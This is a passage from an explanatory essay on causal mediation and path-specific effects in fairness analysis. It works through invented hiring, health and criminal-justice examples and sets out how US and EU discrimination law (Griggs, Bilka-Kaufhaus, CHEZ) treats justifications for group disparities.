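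The share to use therefore depends on the plan. In Pearl's example of racial gaps in earnings, TE − NDE is the most that programmes for equal education could remove, and TE − NIE is the most that ending discrimination by employers could remove. In the marker example, lowering group 1's marker rate to 20% would reduce its risk by 8.4 points, and removing the other influences would reduce it by 6. Each figure is correct for a programme that runs alone, but they add up to 14.4 points, which is more than the whole gap. A health ministry that adds them will therefore overstate what the two programmes can achieve together.

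The two shares can differ even when the analyst's model contains no interaction between A and the mediator. Pearl considers a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which A raises the mediator by 0.5 and A and the mediator each have a coefficient of 0.5. The usual calculation multiplies the coefficients along the indirect path to get 0.25 and divides that by 0.5 + 0.25, so it counts one third of the effect as mediated, whatever the baseline risk. Pearl's formulas give a sufficient share of 28% and a necessary share of 39% when the baseline risk is 12%. When the baseline risk is 88%, the sufficient share is 40% and the necessary share is 27%.

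### Why the paths have no separate contributions

Weinberger argues in *Path-Specific Effects* that it is misleading to think of these effects as dividing the total effect among the paths. If A and the mediator interact, A's influence along the direct path depends on the mediator, which depends on A, so there is no answer to how much the direct path contributes on its own. We can still say how a particular change in A would alter the outcome if only one path transmitted the change and everything off that path behaved as though A had stayed the same.

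Two extreme cases show why this matters. Suppose everyone in group 1 has the marker and nobody in group 0 does.

- If only marker carriers in group 1 fall ill, both paths are needed. The total effect is 100 points, but the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero.
- If either carrying the marker or belonging to group 1 is enough to make a person ill, the total effect is again 100 points. The natural direct and indirect effects are now 100 points each.

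When both are needed, the marker's share is 0% by one measure and 100% by the other, and these values swap when either one is enough.

Shares also stop making sense as proportions when paths work in opposite directions. In Weinberger's main example, an old one from philosophy, the contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the pill adds 5 points directly and removes 4 by preventing pregnancy, the total effect is 1 point and the "shares" are 500% and −400%. Similarly, two groups can be hired at the same rate even though the better qualified group faces discrimination. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) point out in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects* that most existing measures of discrimination cannot be interpreted as proportions, and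 they propose new ones that can.

### The direction of the change

Weinberger's *Path-Specific Discrimination* (2022) applies the argument to race. Changing race from black to white has a different direct effect from changing it from white to black, so a path's "contribution" is ambiguous.

In an invented example, an employer hires only applicants with a certificate. Half of the male applicants have one, but only 20% of the female applicants do. Among those with certificates, the employer hires 80% of the men and 60% of the women. It therefore hires 40% of all male applicants and 12% of all female applicants.

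If the employer treated the women as men, and the women kept their qualifications, 16% of them would get the job, so the direct effect of changing female to male is 4 points. If the employer treated the men as women, 30% of them would get the job, a drop of 10 points. The two figures differ because this employer's prejudice affects only people with a certificate, and more men than women have one.

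Either figure could be what the appeals court had in mind. Nabi and Shpitser start from a woman and ask what would have happened to a man with her characteristics, which gives 4 points. Pearl interprets the same ruling by starting from men and computes how male hiring would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women, which gives 10 points. The ruling concerns the employee who brings the case, so starting from the women seems closer to it. For race, Weinberger likewise starts from the black applicant, asking whether she would have been more likely to get the job if she had been non-black but had the qualifications she has as a result of being black.

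For a forecast of the gap under equal treatment, the choice depends on which standard the employer would apply to everyone. The gap would shrink from 28 points to 24 under the men's standard, or to 18 under the women's.

Now suppose that no woman holds a certificate. The direct effect of changing female to male falls to zero, because the employer would reject these women even if they were men. But the employer is as prejudiced as before and would reject some qualified women if any applied, so the path from sex to the decision still exists. Weinberger considers it a neglected question whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects.

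### From data to effects

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in a person, because nobody belongs to both groups. Researchers therefore need an identification result, which shows that the data determine the quantity if certain assumptions hold. For natural effects this is the mediation formula:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_z Σ_m E[Y | A = a, M = m, Z = z] · P(M = m | A = a′, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

The formula does what the marker example did, separately for each value z of the confounders. It takes the average outcomes of group a at each value of the mediator, weights them by how common that value is in group a′, and then averages over z. Substituting it into the definitions gives

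NDE = Σ_z Σ_m (E[Y | A = 1, m, z] − E[Y | A = 0, m, z]) · P(m | A = 0, z) · P(z)

NIE = Σ_z Σ_m E[Y | A = 0, m, z] · (P(m | A = 1, z) − P(m | A = 0, z)) · P(z)

The data must contain people with each combination of values that the formula uses. The formula also needs these assumptions about people who share the same Z:

- No unmeasured factor links A with the mediator or with the outcome.
- No unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome.
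- A does not influence any other variable that in turn influences both the mediator and the outcome.

Nabi and Shpitser state part of this as the condition that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) given Z. When a and a′ differ, the condition relates what would happen to the same person in two different groups, so no experiment can fully check it. Pearl notes a similar obstacle in the aspirin case, where a researcher cannot learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating that patient.

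The formula can be badly wrong when a factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the marker in the earlier example is harmless, and exposure to a chemical causes both the marker and the disease. In both groups, 50% of people have low exposure, 30% medium and 20% high. In group 0, only people with high exposure develop the marker, and their risk of disease is 30%, compared with 10% for everyone else in the group. People in group 1 are more sensitive to the chemical, so those with medium or high exposure develop the marker. Their risk of disease is 40%, compared with 12% for those with low exposure.

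The numbers are the same as in the original table. The marker occurs in 20% and 50% of people in the two groups, and the risks are 10%, 30%, 12% and 40%. The mediation formula would still attribute 6 or 8.4 points to the marker, although the true figure is zero and removing the protein from everyone's blood would prevent no disease. A larger study would not help unless it measured exposure. Kruskal raised the same kind of problem about the Berkeley applicants' state of residence.

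### Several mediators

The 50-or-70 problem recurs within the indirect effect when a gap runs through more than one mediator. An employer might ignore sex and hire exactly the applicants who have both a certificate and five years' experience. Half of the men and 20% of the women have the certificate, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women have the experience. If certificate and experience are independent within each sex, the employer would hire 40% of the men and 8% of the women, a gap of 32 points.

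| | Certificate adds | Experience adds |
|---|---|---|
| Women get the men's certificate rate first | 12 points | 20 points |
| Women get the men's experience rate first | 24 points | 8 points |

There is no direct effect here, and the indirect effect is 32 points either way. But the certificate accounts for 12 or 24 of those points, depending on which of the two rates the analyst changes first.

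*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes two conventions for such cases. A sequential decomposition takes the paths in a fixed order, and its parts always add up to the total. A reference-zero decomposition measures each path while the others stay at baseline. In the hiring example, the reference-zero method assigns 12 points to the certificate and 8 to experience, and leaves the remaining 12 unassigned.

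*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the mediators makes no difference under two fairly strict conditions, namely that the mediators are independent given A and Z and that the model is linear. For example, suppose a certificate raises the chance of a job by 30 percentage points and sufficient experience raises it by 20, whatever else the applicant has. The certificate then accounts for 0.3 × 30 = 9 points of the gap and experience for 0.4 × 20 = 8, in either order. The model is not linear for the employer who insists on both.

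If one mediator influences another, the analyst also has to decide where to count the path that runs through both. In the earlier hiring graph, for example, education (M) influences work experience (X). Four paths lead from sex to the outcome through some combination of the two, including the direct path. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) divides the total effect into only three parts, because it counts A → M → X → Y with education, the earlier mediator. Following *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020), one can write the three parts as steps from E[Y(0)] to E[Y(1)], where X(a, m) is the experience a person would have with sex a and education m:

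- The direct effect is the step from E[Y(0)] to E[Y(1, M(0), X(0, M(0)))].
- The effect through education is the step from there to E[Y(1, M(1), X(0, M(1)))].
- The effect through experience but not education is the last step, to E[Y(1)].

Changing the order of the steps generally changes their sizes. With K ordered mediators there are (K + 1)! possible orders, according to *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (2020), which means 6 orders for two mediators and 720 for five. The causal graph fixes the order in which the mediators occur, but not the order in which the analyst should change them in the calculation. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) therefore presents its decomposition as one valid choice among several.

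Sometimes no single mediator accounts for a gap. Suppose an employer requires both a certificate and experience. Half of the men and half of the women have the certificate, and half of each have the experience. The men with the certificate also have the experience, but the women with the certificate lack it. The employer then hires half of the men and none of the women, even though the sexes do not differ on either requirement alone. A method by Vansteelandt and Daniel measures each mediator's effect by drawing its values at random from one group's distribution or the other's. *Where Do the Returns to Schooling Come From* (2025) explains that this method needs an extra term for changes in how the mediators depend on each other. In this example, the extra term equals the entire 50-point gap.

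### The recanting witness

Researchers cannot calculate some path-specific effects even if they can run any experiment. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) explain why in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, using the example of AZT, a drug for AIDS. In their simplified graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors prescribe for it. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. The researcher would need to know whether each patient would have pneumonia with AZT, to work out its direct effect on survival, and whether the same patient would have it without AZT, to work out the antibiotics, but no experiment reveals both.

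Researchers call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness because the calculation needs two different values of it for the same person, like two conflicting statements from one witness. On a graph, a variable W is a recanting witness if the effect of interest includes one path from A through W to Y but excludes another that follows the same route from A to W and then a different route to Y. Avin and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be identified when there is such a variable, and that nothing else prevents identification if the graph has no hidden common causes. Headaches, another side effect in their example, don't cause this problem, because they affect survival only through painkillers.

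This is a serious limit on labelling paths instead of variables, as Chiappa and Gillam do. In the rowing example, the employer allows A → M → Ŷ but forbids A → M → H → Ŷ, so education (M) is a recanting witness.

Suppose that half of the women and half of the men have a degree, that all graduates row and nobody else does, and that a screening program accepts only graduates who do not row, so it accepts nobody. Now change sex from female to male along A → M → Ŷ only, so that each woman gets the degree status she would have had as a man but keeps her actual hobby. If sex makes no difference to anyone's education, the program still accepts nobody. If every woman without a degree would have had one as a man, and every woman with a degree would not have, the program accepts half of the women. The effect is therefore 0 or 50 percentage points, and we cannot tell which from any experiment on groups,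 because half of each sex has a degree in both cases.

The third assumption of the mediation formula rules out the same problem. Suppose group membership affects pollution in a person's neighbourhood, which raises both the marker and the risk of disease. The full effect through the marker then includes A → pollution → M → Y and leaves out A → pollution → Y, which makes pollution a recanting witness. This will be common when A is race or sex, since either can affect income, housing and much else that comes before the mediator.

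If analysts have recorded the pollution and there is no hidden confounding, they can still identify the effect through pollution and the marker taken together. They can also identify the effect along A → M → Y alone, with pollution left as it would be in group 0. Assuming a linear model would help too, because the effect along each path is then the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

Another option is to estimate a different quantity, the randomized interventional analogue, in which each person gets a mediator value drawn at random from a group's distribution instead of the value that person would have had. These effects are easier to identify, and many applied researchers use them. But Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024) warn in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* that researchers often interpret them as natural effects, for which they can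 be poor substitutes.

For example, suppose that in half of the population, belonging to group 1 produces the marker, which is harmless to them. The other half never develop the marker, though it would raise their risk by 20 points. If nobody has recorded who is in which half, a random draw from group 1's distribution gives the marker to half of everyone, including half of the vulnerable people, and raises the average risk by 5 points. The natural indirect effect, however, is zero, because group membership never gives the marker to anyone it would harm.

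Díaz (2022) proposes interventions that change the information passing along an arrow of the causal graph without setting the variable at either end. These interventions give path-specific decompositions that are identifiable from data, and Díaz suggests using them for causes that nobody can manipulate, such as race or genetics.

Nabi and Shpitser criticize an earlier method for applying an ad hoc repair when the discriminatory effect is not identifiable. They argue that if the data do not determine the effect, nobody can remove it without further assumptions. For predictions of reoffending, they would rather have no method for now than a correction that leaves the discrimination in place.

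## What reasons make a path legitimate?

The definitions and calculations so far assume that each path has already been labeled legitimate or illegitimate. A causal graph cannot supply those labels, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out in the Berkeley admissions case.

Researchers have given four main reasons for accepting a path. The path may run through the fact the decision is about. The mediator may reflect people's own choices. The groups may differ on the mediator for reasons that involve no injustice. Finally, equity may be defined as comparing people who are alike on the mediator. Each reason leads to the wrong answer, or to no answer, in some cases.

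### The fact the decision is about

A criminal trial should turn on one fact, which is whether the defendant committed the crime. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, use trials to work out which influences of race on a verdict are unfair. Let Y = 1 if the defendant is guilty and D = 1 if the court convicts. Suppose that employers discriminate against one race, that its members are poorer as a result, and that poverty leads some of them to commit burglary. If the court relies on fingerprints, race influences the verdict along the path

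A → income → Y → fingerprints → D.

A burglar could truthfully say that, had he been white, he would probably not have burgled anyone, and so the court would probably have acquitted him. Di Bello and colleagues think that he has no complaint against the court, though he may have one against society. The case is different if the prosecution presents his low income as evidence of guilt. The path A → income → D does not pass through guilt, so an innocent man runs a higher risk of conviction partly because of his race.

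Evidence that the crime itself produced can be biased too. In one example, witnesses always tell the truth but are willing to testify only against Black people, so race influences who faces this reliable testimony.

These cases suggest a simple rule: a path is legitimate only if it contains Y. Di Bello and colleagues find this rule too crude. Where segregation has left Black people living closer to high-crime areas, witnesses more often see innocent Black people near crime scenes. Courts can hardly ban eyewitness testimony, so the proposed remedy is to give it less weight against Black defendants, by just enough to cancel the extra risk. This adjustment creates a new path from race to the verdict, which the simple rule forbids.

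Their own principle, causal equal protection, therefore looks at the total influence of all the paths that skip Y:

P(D = 1 | do(A = 1), do(Y = 0)) = P(D = 1 | do(A = 0), do(Y = 0))

Fixing Y at 0 (innocent) removes any influence race has through actual guilt. The two sides are then the risks an innocent person would face as a member of each group.

If we replaced each "do" with ordinary conditioning, this would be the part of equalized odds that concerns innocent people. The two criteria can give different results, as another of their examples shows when we add invented numbers. Suppose prosecutors charge white people only on strong evidence, while half of the innocent Black defendants face weak evidence. The jury convicts innocent white defendants in 10% of strong cases and would convict none in weak ones. It convicts innocent Black defendants in 16% of strong cases and 4% of weak ones.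 The jury then convicts 10% of innocent defendants of each race, but it would have convicted only 5% of the innocent Black defendants if it had taken them for white.

This jury violates causal equal protection, but only if the analyst takes the strength of the evidence as given. If the graph includes an arrow from race to the strength of the evidence, the prosecutors' bias and the jury's bias cancel out and the formula holds. Di Bello and colleagues accept such cancelling because they care about the overall risk. Salimi and colleagues add tests to justifiable fairness to detect it.

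Footprints are also a problem for the formula. If a burglar left prints in a US men's size 10, the evidence can incriminate only people with feet of that size, most of whom are men. Di Bello and colleagues reply that shoe size matters only in combination with what happened at the scene, so its influence runs through the crime. This is not quite convincing, because an innocent man with size 10 feet still matches the prints, unlike an innocent woman with smaller feet. He therefore faces a higher risk than she does even though both are innocent, yet few people would call footprints unfair evidence.

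Educational testing reached a similar idea decades earlier. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, check each question for differential item functioning. With M for ability and Y for the answer, a question has this defect if it violates parity conditional on M, so that equally able people from the two groups have different chances of getting it right. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, give two examples from mathematics exams. About 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a question about basketball on the SAT, the American college admission test, in the 1980s. A 2019 exam in New York required students to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three, which is harder for those still learning English. (The basketball figure does not prove bias by itself, because it does not compare boys and girls of equal ability.)

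*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) describes a causal version in which ability is a legitimate mediator. The path through ability (A → M → Y) is permissible, and only the direct path (A → Y) counts as bias in the question. Which path a skill belongs to depends on what the test is for. Knowing the word "tricycle" is irrelevant to algebra, but on an English exam it would be part of the ability the test measures.

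Trials and exams concern something that is already true of the person, but most lending and hiring decisions concern the future. A bank deciding on a loan has only predictors of repayment, not evidence produced by it, because the applicant hasn't repaid anything yet. If Y is future job performance, causal equal protection forbids the employer to use education whenever sex influences education, unless something else offsets that influence. An employer can avoid this restriction by saying that the decision is about whether the applicant is qualified today. But then the outcome depends heavily on how employers describe their decisions, and one who claims to hire for "cultural fit" could make a hobby the fact at issue. Courts check such claims through the doctrine of business necessity. Di Bello and colleagues leave open how far their argument extends beyond trials.

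### Choice and responsibility

Salimi and colleagues treat department as an admissible variable at Berkeley, so they count a gap that runs only through department as justified. The natural reason is that applicants choose their department. If a woman would rather study literature than engineering, the university doesn't wrong her by considering her for literature, even if literature has fewer places per applicant.

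*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes the conclusion of Bickel and his colleagues that "socialisation and education" steer women into subjects that are more crowded, less well funded and often worse for employment. On this view, the admissions gap was unfair even though the committees treated women fairly.

So how free does a choice have to be? Medicine has a fairly exact standard. The US Congress asked the Institute of Medicine, whose work the National Academies now continue, to study racial gaps in health care. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Unequal Treatment* of 2003, does not count a gap as a disparity if it reflects patients' preferences. But a footnote restricts this to choices that rest on "a full and accurate understanding of treatment options". If doctors explain an operation badly to minority patients and more of them refuse it, the resulting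 gap is a disparity. (The committee found that refusal rates differed only slightly and did not fully explain the gaps in treatment.)

By this standard, department choice would justify the Berkeley gap if the women knew how crowded and poorly funded their fields were. The standard does not address Bickel's worry, because someone who grew up believing that engineering is for men may know every admission rate and still not apply to engineering.

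Even a free choice justifies only the first arrow of A → M → D. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with 100 places. Department 1 attracts 70 of the men and 30 of the women, and the rest apply to department 2. The university gives 80 places to department 1 and 20 to department 2, and each department admits men and women at the same rate. As a result, the university admits 62% of the men and 38% of the women.

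Whether this is fair depends on why department 2 got only 20 places. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) observes that the arrow M → D would be unfair if the college lowered admission rates in the departments that women choose more often. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) compares a university that wants the right number of students in each department with one that covertly uses department to shift the balance of the sexes. Both universities look only at department, so the path from sex to admission is the same. To tell them apart, an auditor has to find out what each university was trying to do.

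Many mediators reflect both choice and circumstance. Grades, for example, depend on effort but also on how much time a student had. Crediting only the part of the grade that the protected attribute does not explain, as the earlier correction for work experience did, can go wrong. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Anyone with this disability who applies to law school is probably exceptional. But a standard causal model compares these applicants only with one another, so it predicts that a typical one would have been an average applicant without the disability. The model does not account for their extra effort because everyone in the comparison made it.

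### Where the group difference came from

The poor defendant's complaint was partly that discrimination had made him poor. If a court holds his poverty against him, it adds a second harm to the first. Di Bello and colleagues connect this with Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. It suggests that a mediator is legitimate only if the group difference in it does not come from injustice. Work experience, for example, would not be a legitimate mediator if women have less of it because employers push mothers out.

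It is hard to decide how far back to look for injustice, because few mediators of racial differences in the United States would count as legitimate if one looked back far enough. In *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, the epidemiologist Jackson (2019) draws a causal graph in which slavery, Jim Crow laws and housing policy help explain racial differences in education, insurance, diabetes and blood pressure. If an unjust history were enough to disqualify a mediator, a hospital could not consider diabetes when choosing a treatment, which would most harm the patients whom injustice has already made ill.

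How the decision uses the mediator therefore matters. A hospital that gives more care to sicker patients partly makes up for the injustice behind their illness, while an insurer that charges them higher premiums adds to it. The test works better as a warning against worsening an earlier injustice than as a rule about which variables are free of past injustice.

Some would say that even this asks too much of a decision-maker, who did not commit the earlier wrong. Di Bello and colleagues grant that the objection is somewhat plausible, since it is unclear whether the defendant should complain to the court or to society at large. They answer that people who design systems with lasting effects on others have a responsibility to consider the society around them. In their view, the court must not treat poverty as evidence of guilt, but it may still convict a guilty man whose poverty led him to crime.

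Jackson draws the line differently, by asking what an institution can do now. A clinic cannot undo the years without insurance in which a patient developed diabetes, but it can refer the patient to a specialist. If it does this less well for Black patients, it contributes to the health gap between Black and white patients. Holding institutions responsible for everything that happened earlier can also backfire. Suppose a regulator ranks clinics by how well they control high blood pressure in Black and white patients, without adjusting for existing illness. Clinics that serve the sickest patients may then score worst, which gives them a reason to avoid such patients.

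A mediator can also arise without any injustice and still be a bad reason. Di Bello and colleagues imagine that people of one race, for cultural reasons, freely choose a modest life over the "rat race" and so earn less. Nobody wronged them, but it would still seem unfair for a court to treat their low income as a sign of guilt. The obvious explanation is that income has too little to do with the fact at issue, which is whether this person committed this crime.

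### Comparing like with like

Health researchers often start by asking which people should be compared. The National Academies' 2003 definition of a disparity excludes differences due to clinical need, the appropriateness of treatment, or preferences. If one group gets more heart surgery because it has more heart disease, the difference in surgery is not a disparity under this definition.

Jackson generalizes this with the notion of an allowable variable, one whose differences between groups the researcher considers fair and therefore evens out before measuring the gap. With L for the allowable variables, the disparity is

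Σ_l (E[Y | A = 1, L = l] − E[Y | A = 0, L = l]) · P(L = l),

where P(L = l) is the distribution of L in both groups together. The formula resembles the one for the natural direct effect, but it makes no causal claim, and it applies whether or not A influences L.

Age shows what the adjustment does. In Jackson's main example, Black patients with high blood pressure are typically younger than white patients, and younger patients find it easier to bring their blood pressure under control. With invented numbers and two groups of equal size:

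| | Aged under 60 | Uncontrolled, under 60 | Uncontrolled, 60 and over | Uncontrolled overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 80% | 30% | 50% | 34% |
| White patients | 30% | 20% | 40% | 34% |

The overall rates are equal, although Black patients do 10 points worse at every age. If we give both groups the combined age distribution (55% under 60 and 45% over), the rates become 39% and 29%, and the 10-point disparity appears.

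*Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) treats age and gender as allowable, but not socio-economic status. Black patients' lower socio-economic status is a main reason they more often live far from pharmacies, healthy food and places to exercise, so adjusting for it would remove much of the disparity the researchers want to measure. They applied their method to a trial with 1,820 patients in Maryland and Pennsylvania. After two years, 46% of Black patients and 29% of white patients in the comparison arm had uncontrolled blood pressure, compared with 43% and 26% in the arm that added care managers. The gap was about 17 points in both arms, with wide margins of error.

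A variable can be allowable for one purpose but not for another. A doctor deciding whether to intensify treatment should consider a patient's blood pressure and diabetes, so a fair comparison of doctors' decisions adjusts for them. A comparison of patients' health might not adjust for them, because barriers to care help explain why Black patients have more diabetes, and good care can limit the damage it does. In a hypothetical example from Jackson and colleagues, doctors intensify treatment 8 percentage points more often for Black patients than for white patients. The difference disappears among patients whose blood pressure is equally well controlled, so need explains all of it. There is no disparity in the decisions, despite a 40-point gap in the patients' health.

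Jackson gives several reasons for calling a variable allowable, and they can conflict. One is that nobody can change the variable, as with age. Researchers often treat genes as allowable for the same reason. But society can respond to things it cannot change, for example by designing programmes that suit older people. Jackson therefore suggests that researchers may leave an innate difference unadjusted when it puts the marginalized group at a disadvantage, but should adjust for it when it would hide a disadvantage. Under this rule, age might no longer be allowable if Black patients were older than white patients. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find every gap that a health system could close. It will not persuade someone who wants a neutral account of which differences are fair, because whether a variable is allowable depends on which group benefits.

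Another reason is that people agree that the criterion is the right basis for a decision. For example, hospitals often consider social support when they decide which patients to list for a transplant. If Black patients have less support, an analyst who accepts the criterion will adjust for it and find a smaller disparity, while one who suspects that the criterion is part of the problem will count the difference due to support as part of the disparity.

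Even the standard definition has changed. The 2003 committee also excluded differences due to access to care, such as insurance. Its successor's report, the National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), mostly uses "inequities" instead of "disparities", partly to emphasize the social and economic conditions that produce them. Allowability makes such choices visible, but researchers still have to make them. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* calls the choice of adjustments a value judgement and reports its analysis with two different sets. Reporting more than one set is sensible when readers are likely to disagree about which adjustments to make.

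### One graph, two labels

In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2024) traces much of this disagreement to how people explain bad outcomes. When a student fails an exam, one person blames the student for not studying and another blames the teacher. Psychologists call the first an internal attribution and the second an external one.

Lam's graph for lending contains the path A → creditworthiness → credit history → D. Two people can accept every arrow in it and still disagree about whether the bank should use race. One thinks that the groups differ in creditworthiness because of how their members behave, and wants the bank to ignore race. The other thinks that the difference comes from past discrimination, and wants the bank to use race to offset it. The first would call the second's policy reverse discrimination, and the second would call the first's covert discrimination.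 Lam associates the first explanation (an internal attribution) with the political right and the second (an external one) with the left, which is a rough generalization.

Some of this dispute is about facts that the graph leaves out. "Creditworthiness" could stand for spending habits, the effects of earlier refusals by prejudiced lenders, or both. An analyst could add these as separate variables and try to measure them, but it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. As Lam notes, past success brings resources that make further success more likely, so a single unfair refusal could damage the credit history that justifies the next refusal.

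But better facts would not end every dispute. Two people could agree that past discrimination explains the whole difference and still disagree about whether this bank has to correct it.

### Prior arrests

Suppose a judge is deciding which defendants to detain before trial, and looks at whether they have been arrested before. In each of two racial groups, 30% of defendants have committed an earlier offence. Because the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, they caught half of its offenders, but only a fifth of the other group's. They never arrested anyone innocent. So 15% of defendants in the first group have an earlier arrest, compared with 6% in the second.

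The judge's decision is about what defendants will do if released. Their future conduct cannot have caused an old arrest, so the path A → arrests → D does not run through the fact at issue, and causal equal protection forbids it unless the judge offsets its influence. The same applies at trial, because the crime in question did not cause the earlier arrest. But if a law sets longer sentences for people with previous convictions, the conviction record is itself the fact at issue, and causal equal protection allows a path through it.

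The two groups chose to offend at the same rate, so choice does not justify the 9-point difference in their arrest records. The whole difference comes from the patrols. Everyone with an arrest did commit an offence, but the police were selective in the same way as the witnesses who tell the truth but testify only against one race.

Whether the difference comes from injustice depends on why the police patrol as they do. If they are prejudiced, a judge who detains people because of their records makes that wrong worse. If they go where residents ask for them, the police may have done nothing wrong, although the segregation that concentrated crime there may be an earlier injustice. A court that used the same records to offer drug treatment or help finding work would not make any earlier wrong worse.

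Whether prior arrests are allowable depends on whose conduct the researcher wants to measure. To find out whether the judge treats the two groups alike, the researcher should compare defendants with the same record. But adjusting for arrests would hide the effect of the patrols, so the researcher should not do it when measuring how the justice system as a whole treats people who have done the same things. If the judge detains everyone with an earlier arrest and nobody else, the disparity is zero by the first measure and 9 points by the second.

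## What does discrimination law accept as a justification?

To decide whether a group difference is justified, courts mainly ask whether the requirement that produces it relates to what the decision is about, which is the first of the four reasons above. They seldom ask whether people chose the mediator freely, or whether a past injustice explains why the groups differ on it.

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't mention any group but disadvantages one group more than others. A claimant has to prove intent only for disparate treatment. In employment, both claims come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

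### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court first accepted impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had employed Black workers at its North Carolina power station only as labourers, and the best-paid labouring job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It dropped that policy in 1965, when Title VII took effect. But labourers then needed a high-school diploma to move to a better department, and new applicants for the better departments also had to pass two aptitude tests.

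The Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the company required diplomas were still doing the same jobs well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests had anything to do with performing the jobs.

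The path here is A → diploma → D. The Court knew that segregated schools had given Black workers a worse education, but the company could still have kept the diploma requirement if the work had required what a high-school graduate knows.

### The three steps

Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion in favor of narrowing such claims, sets out the three steps of a case.

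First, the claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Under a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. In *Griggs*, the diploma requirement gives a ratio of 12/34, or 35%. Title VII does not cover university admissions, but the overall Berkeley figures would also fall short of four fifths, since 34.6/44.2 is 78%.

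However, claimants must show more than an overall gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), non-white workers held most of the cannery jobs at an Alaskan salmon company, and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court required the claimants to identify the practice that produced the difference. At Berkeley, the admissions committees' decisions would be a poor candidate for that practice, because women did about as well as men within most departments. The number of places in each department would be a better candidate.

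Second, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Title VII defines neither phrase, and courts have differed on how strictly to read them. Philadelphia's transit authority, SEPTA, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of the men passed, compared with about 12% of the women. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the time limit had to measure the minimum fitness needed to do the job successfully. SEPTA won in 2002 after showing that people who failed the run usually also failed at the physical tasks of policing.

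Third, even a practice that passes the second step is unlawful if the claimant identifies an equally effective alternative with less impact and the employer refuses to adopt it.

### The test in Europe

EU and UK law similarly distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, such a rule is justified if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

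The European Court of Justice developed the test in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women, from its pension scheme. The store had to show that the exclusion met a real business need, was suited to meeting it, and was necessary for doing so. A measure is not necessary if a milder one would work, so the employer has to show that no milder one would. In the US, the claimant has to identify the alternative.

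European courts also weigh the harm against the aim. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in one mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, compared with 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said people in the district had tampered with meters. The Court of Justice accepted that preventing this was a legitimate aim. But it held that even if nothing milder would work, the practice could still be unlawful if its harm to the residents was out of proportion to the aim. Title VII has no separate step for this.

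Both systems allow the direct path in some cases. Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin where the job really depends on it, but never a particular race. EU and UK law have similar exceptions for occupational requirements, and both also allow employers to justify direct age discrimination.

### From doctrines to paths

The obvious causal translation is that disparate treatment concerns the direct path (A → D), disparate impact concerns the paths through mediators, and business necessity determines which paths are allowed to carry a group difference. This works well for *Griggs*, where the diploma is a mediator that the employer failed to justify, but less well elsewhere.

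One problem is that Title VII asks about the effect of a practice, while direct and indirect effects are effects of A. Let D_r be the decision under a rule r. The claimant compares the gap

P(D_r = 1 | A = 1) − P(D_r = 1 | A = 0)

with the gap there would be without the rule. The intervention is on the rule, so nobody has to imagine changing a person's race or sex. Nor does it matter how A came to be associated with whatever the rule uses. A minimum age excludes more women if the men who apply happen to be older. Kilbertus and colleagues' sceptic would allow the rule, but a court would ask whether the job requires it.

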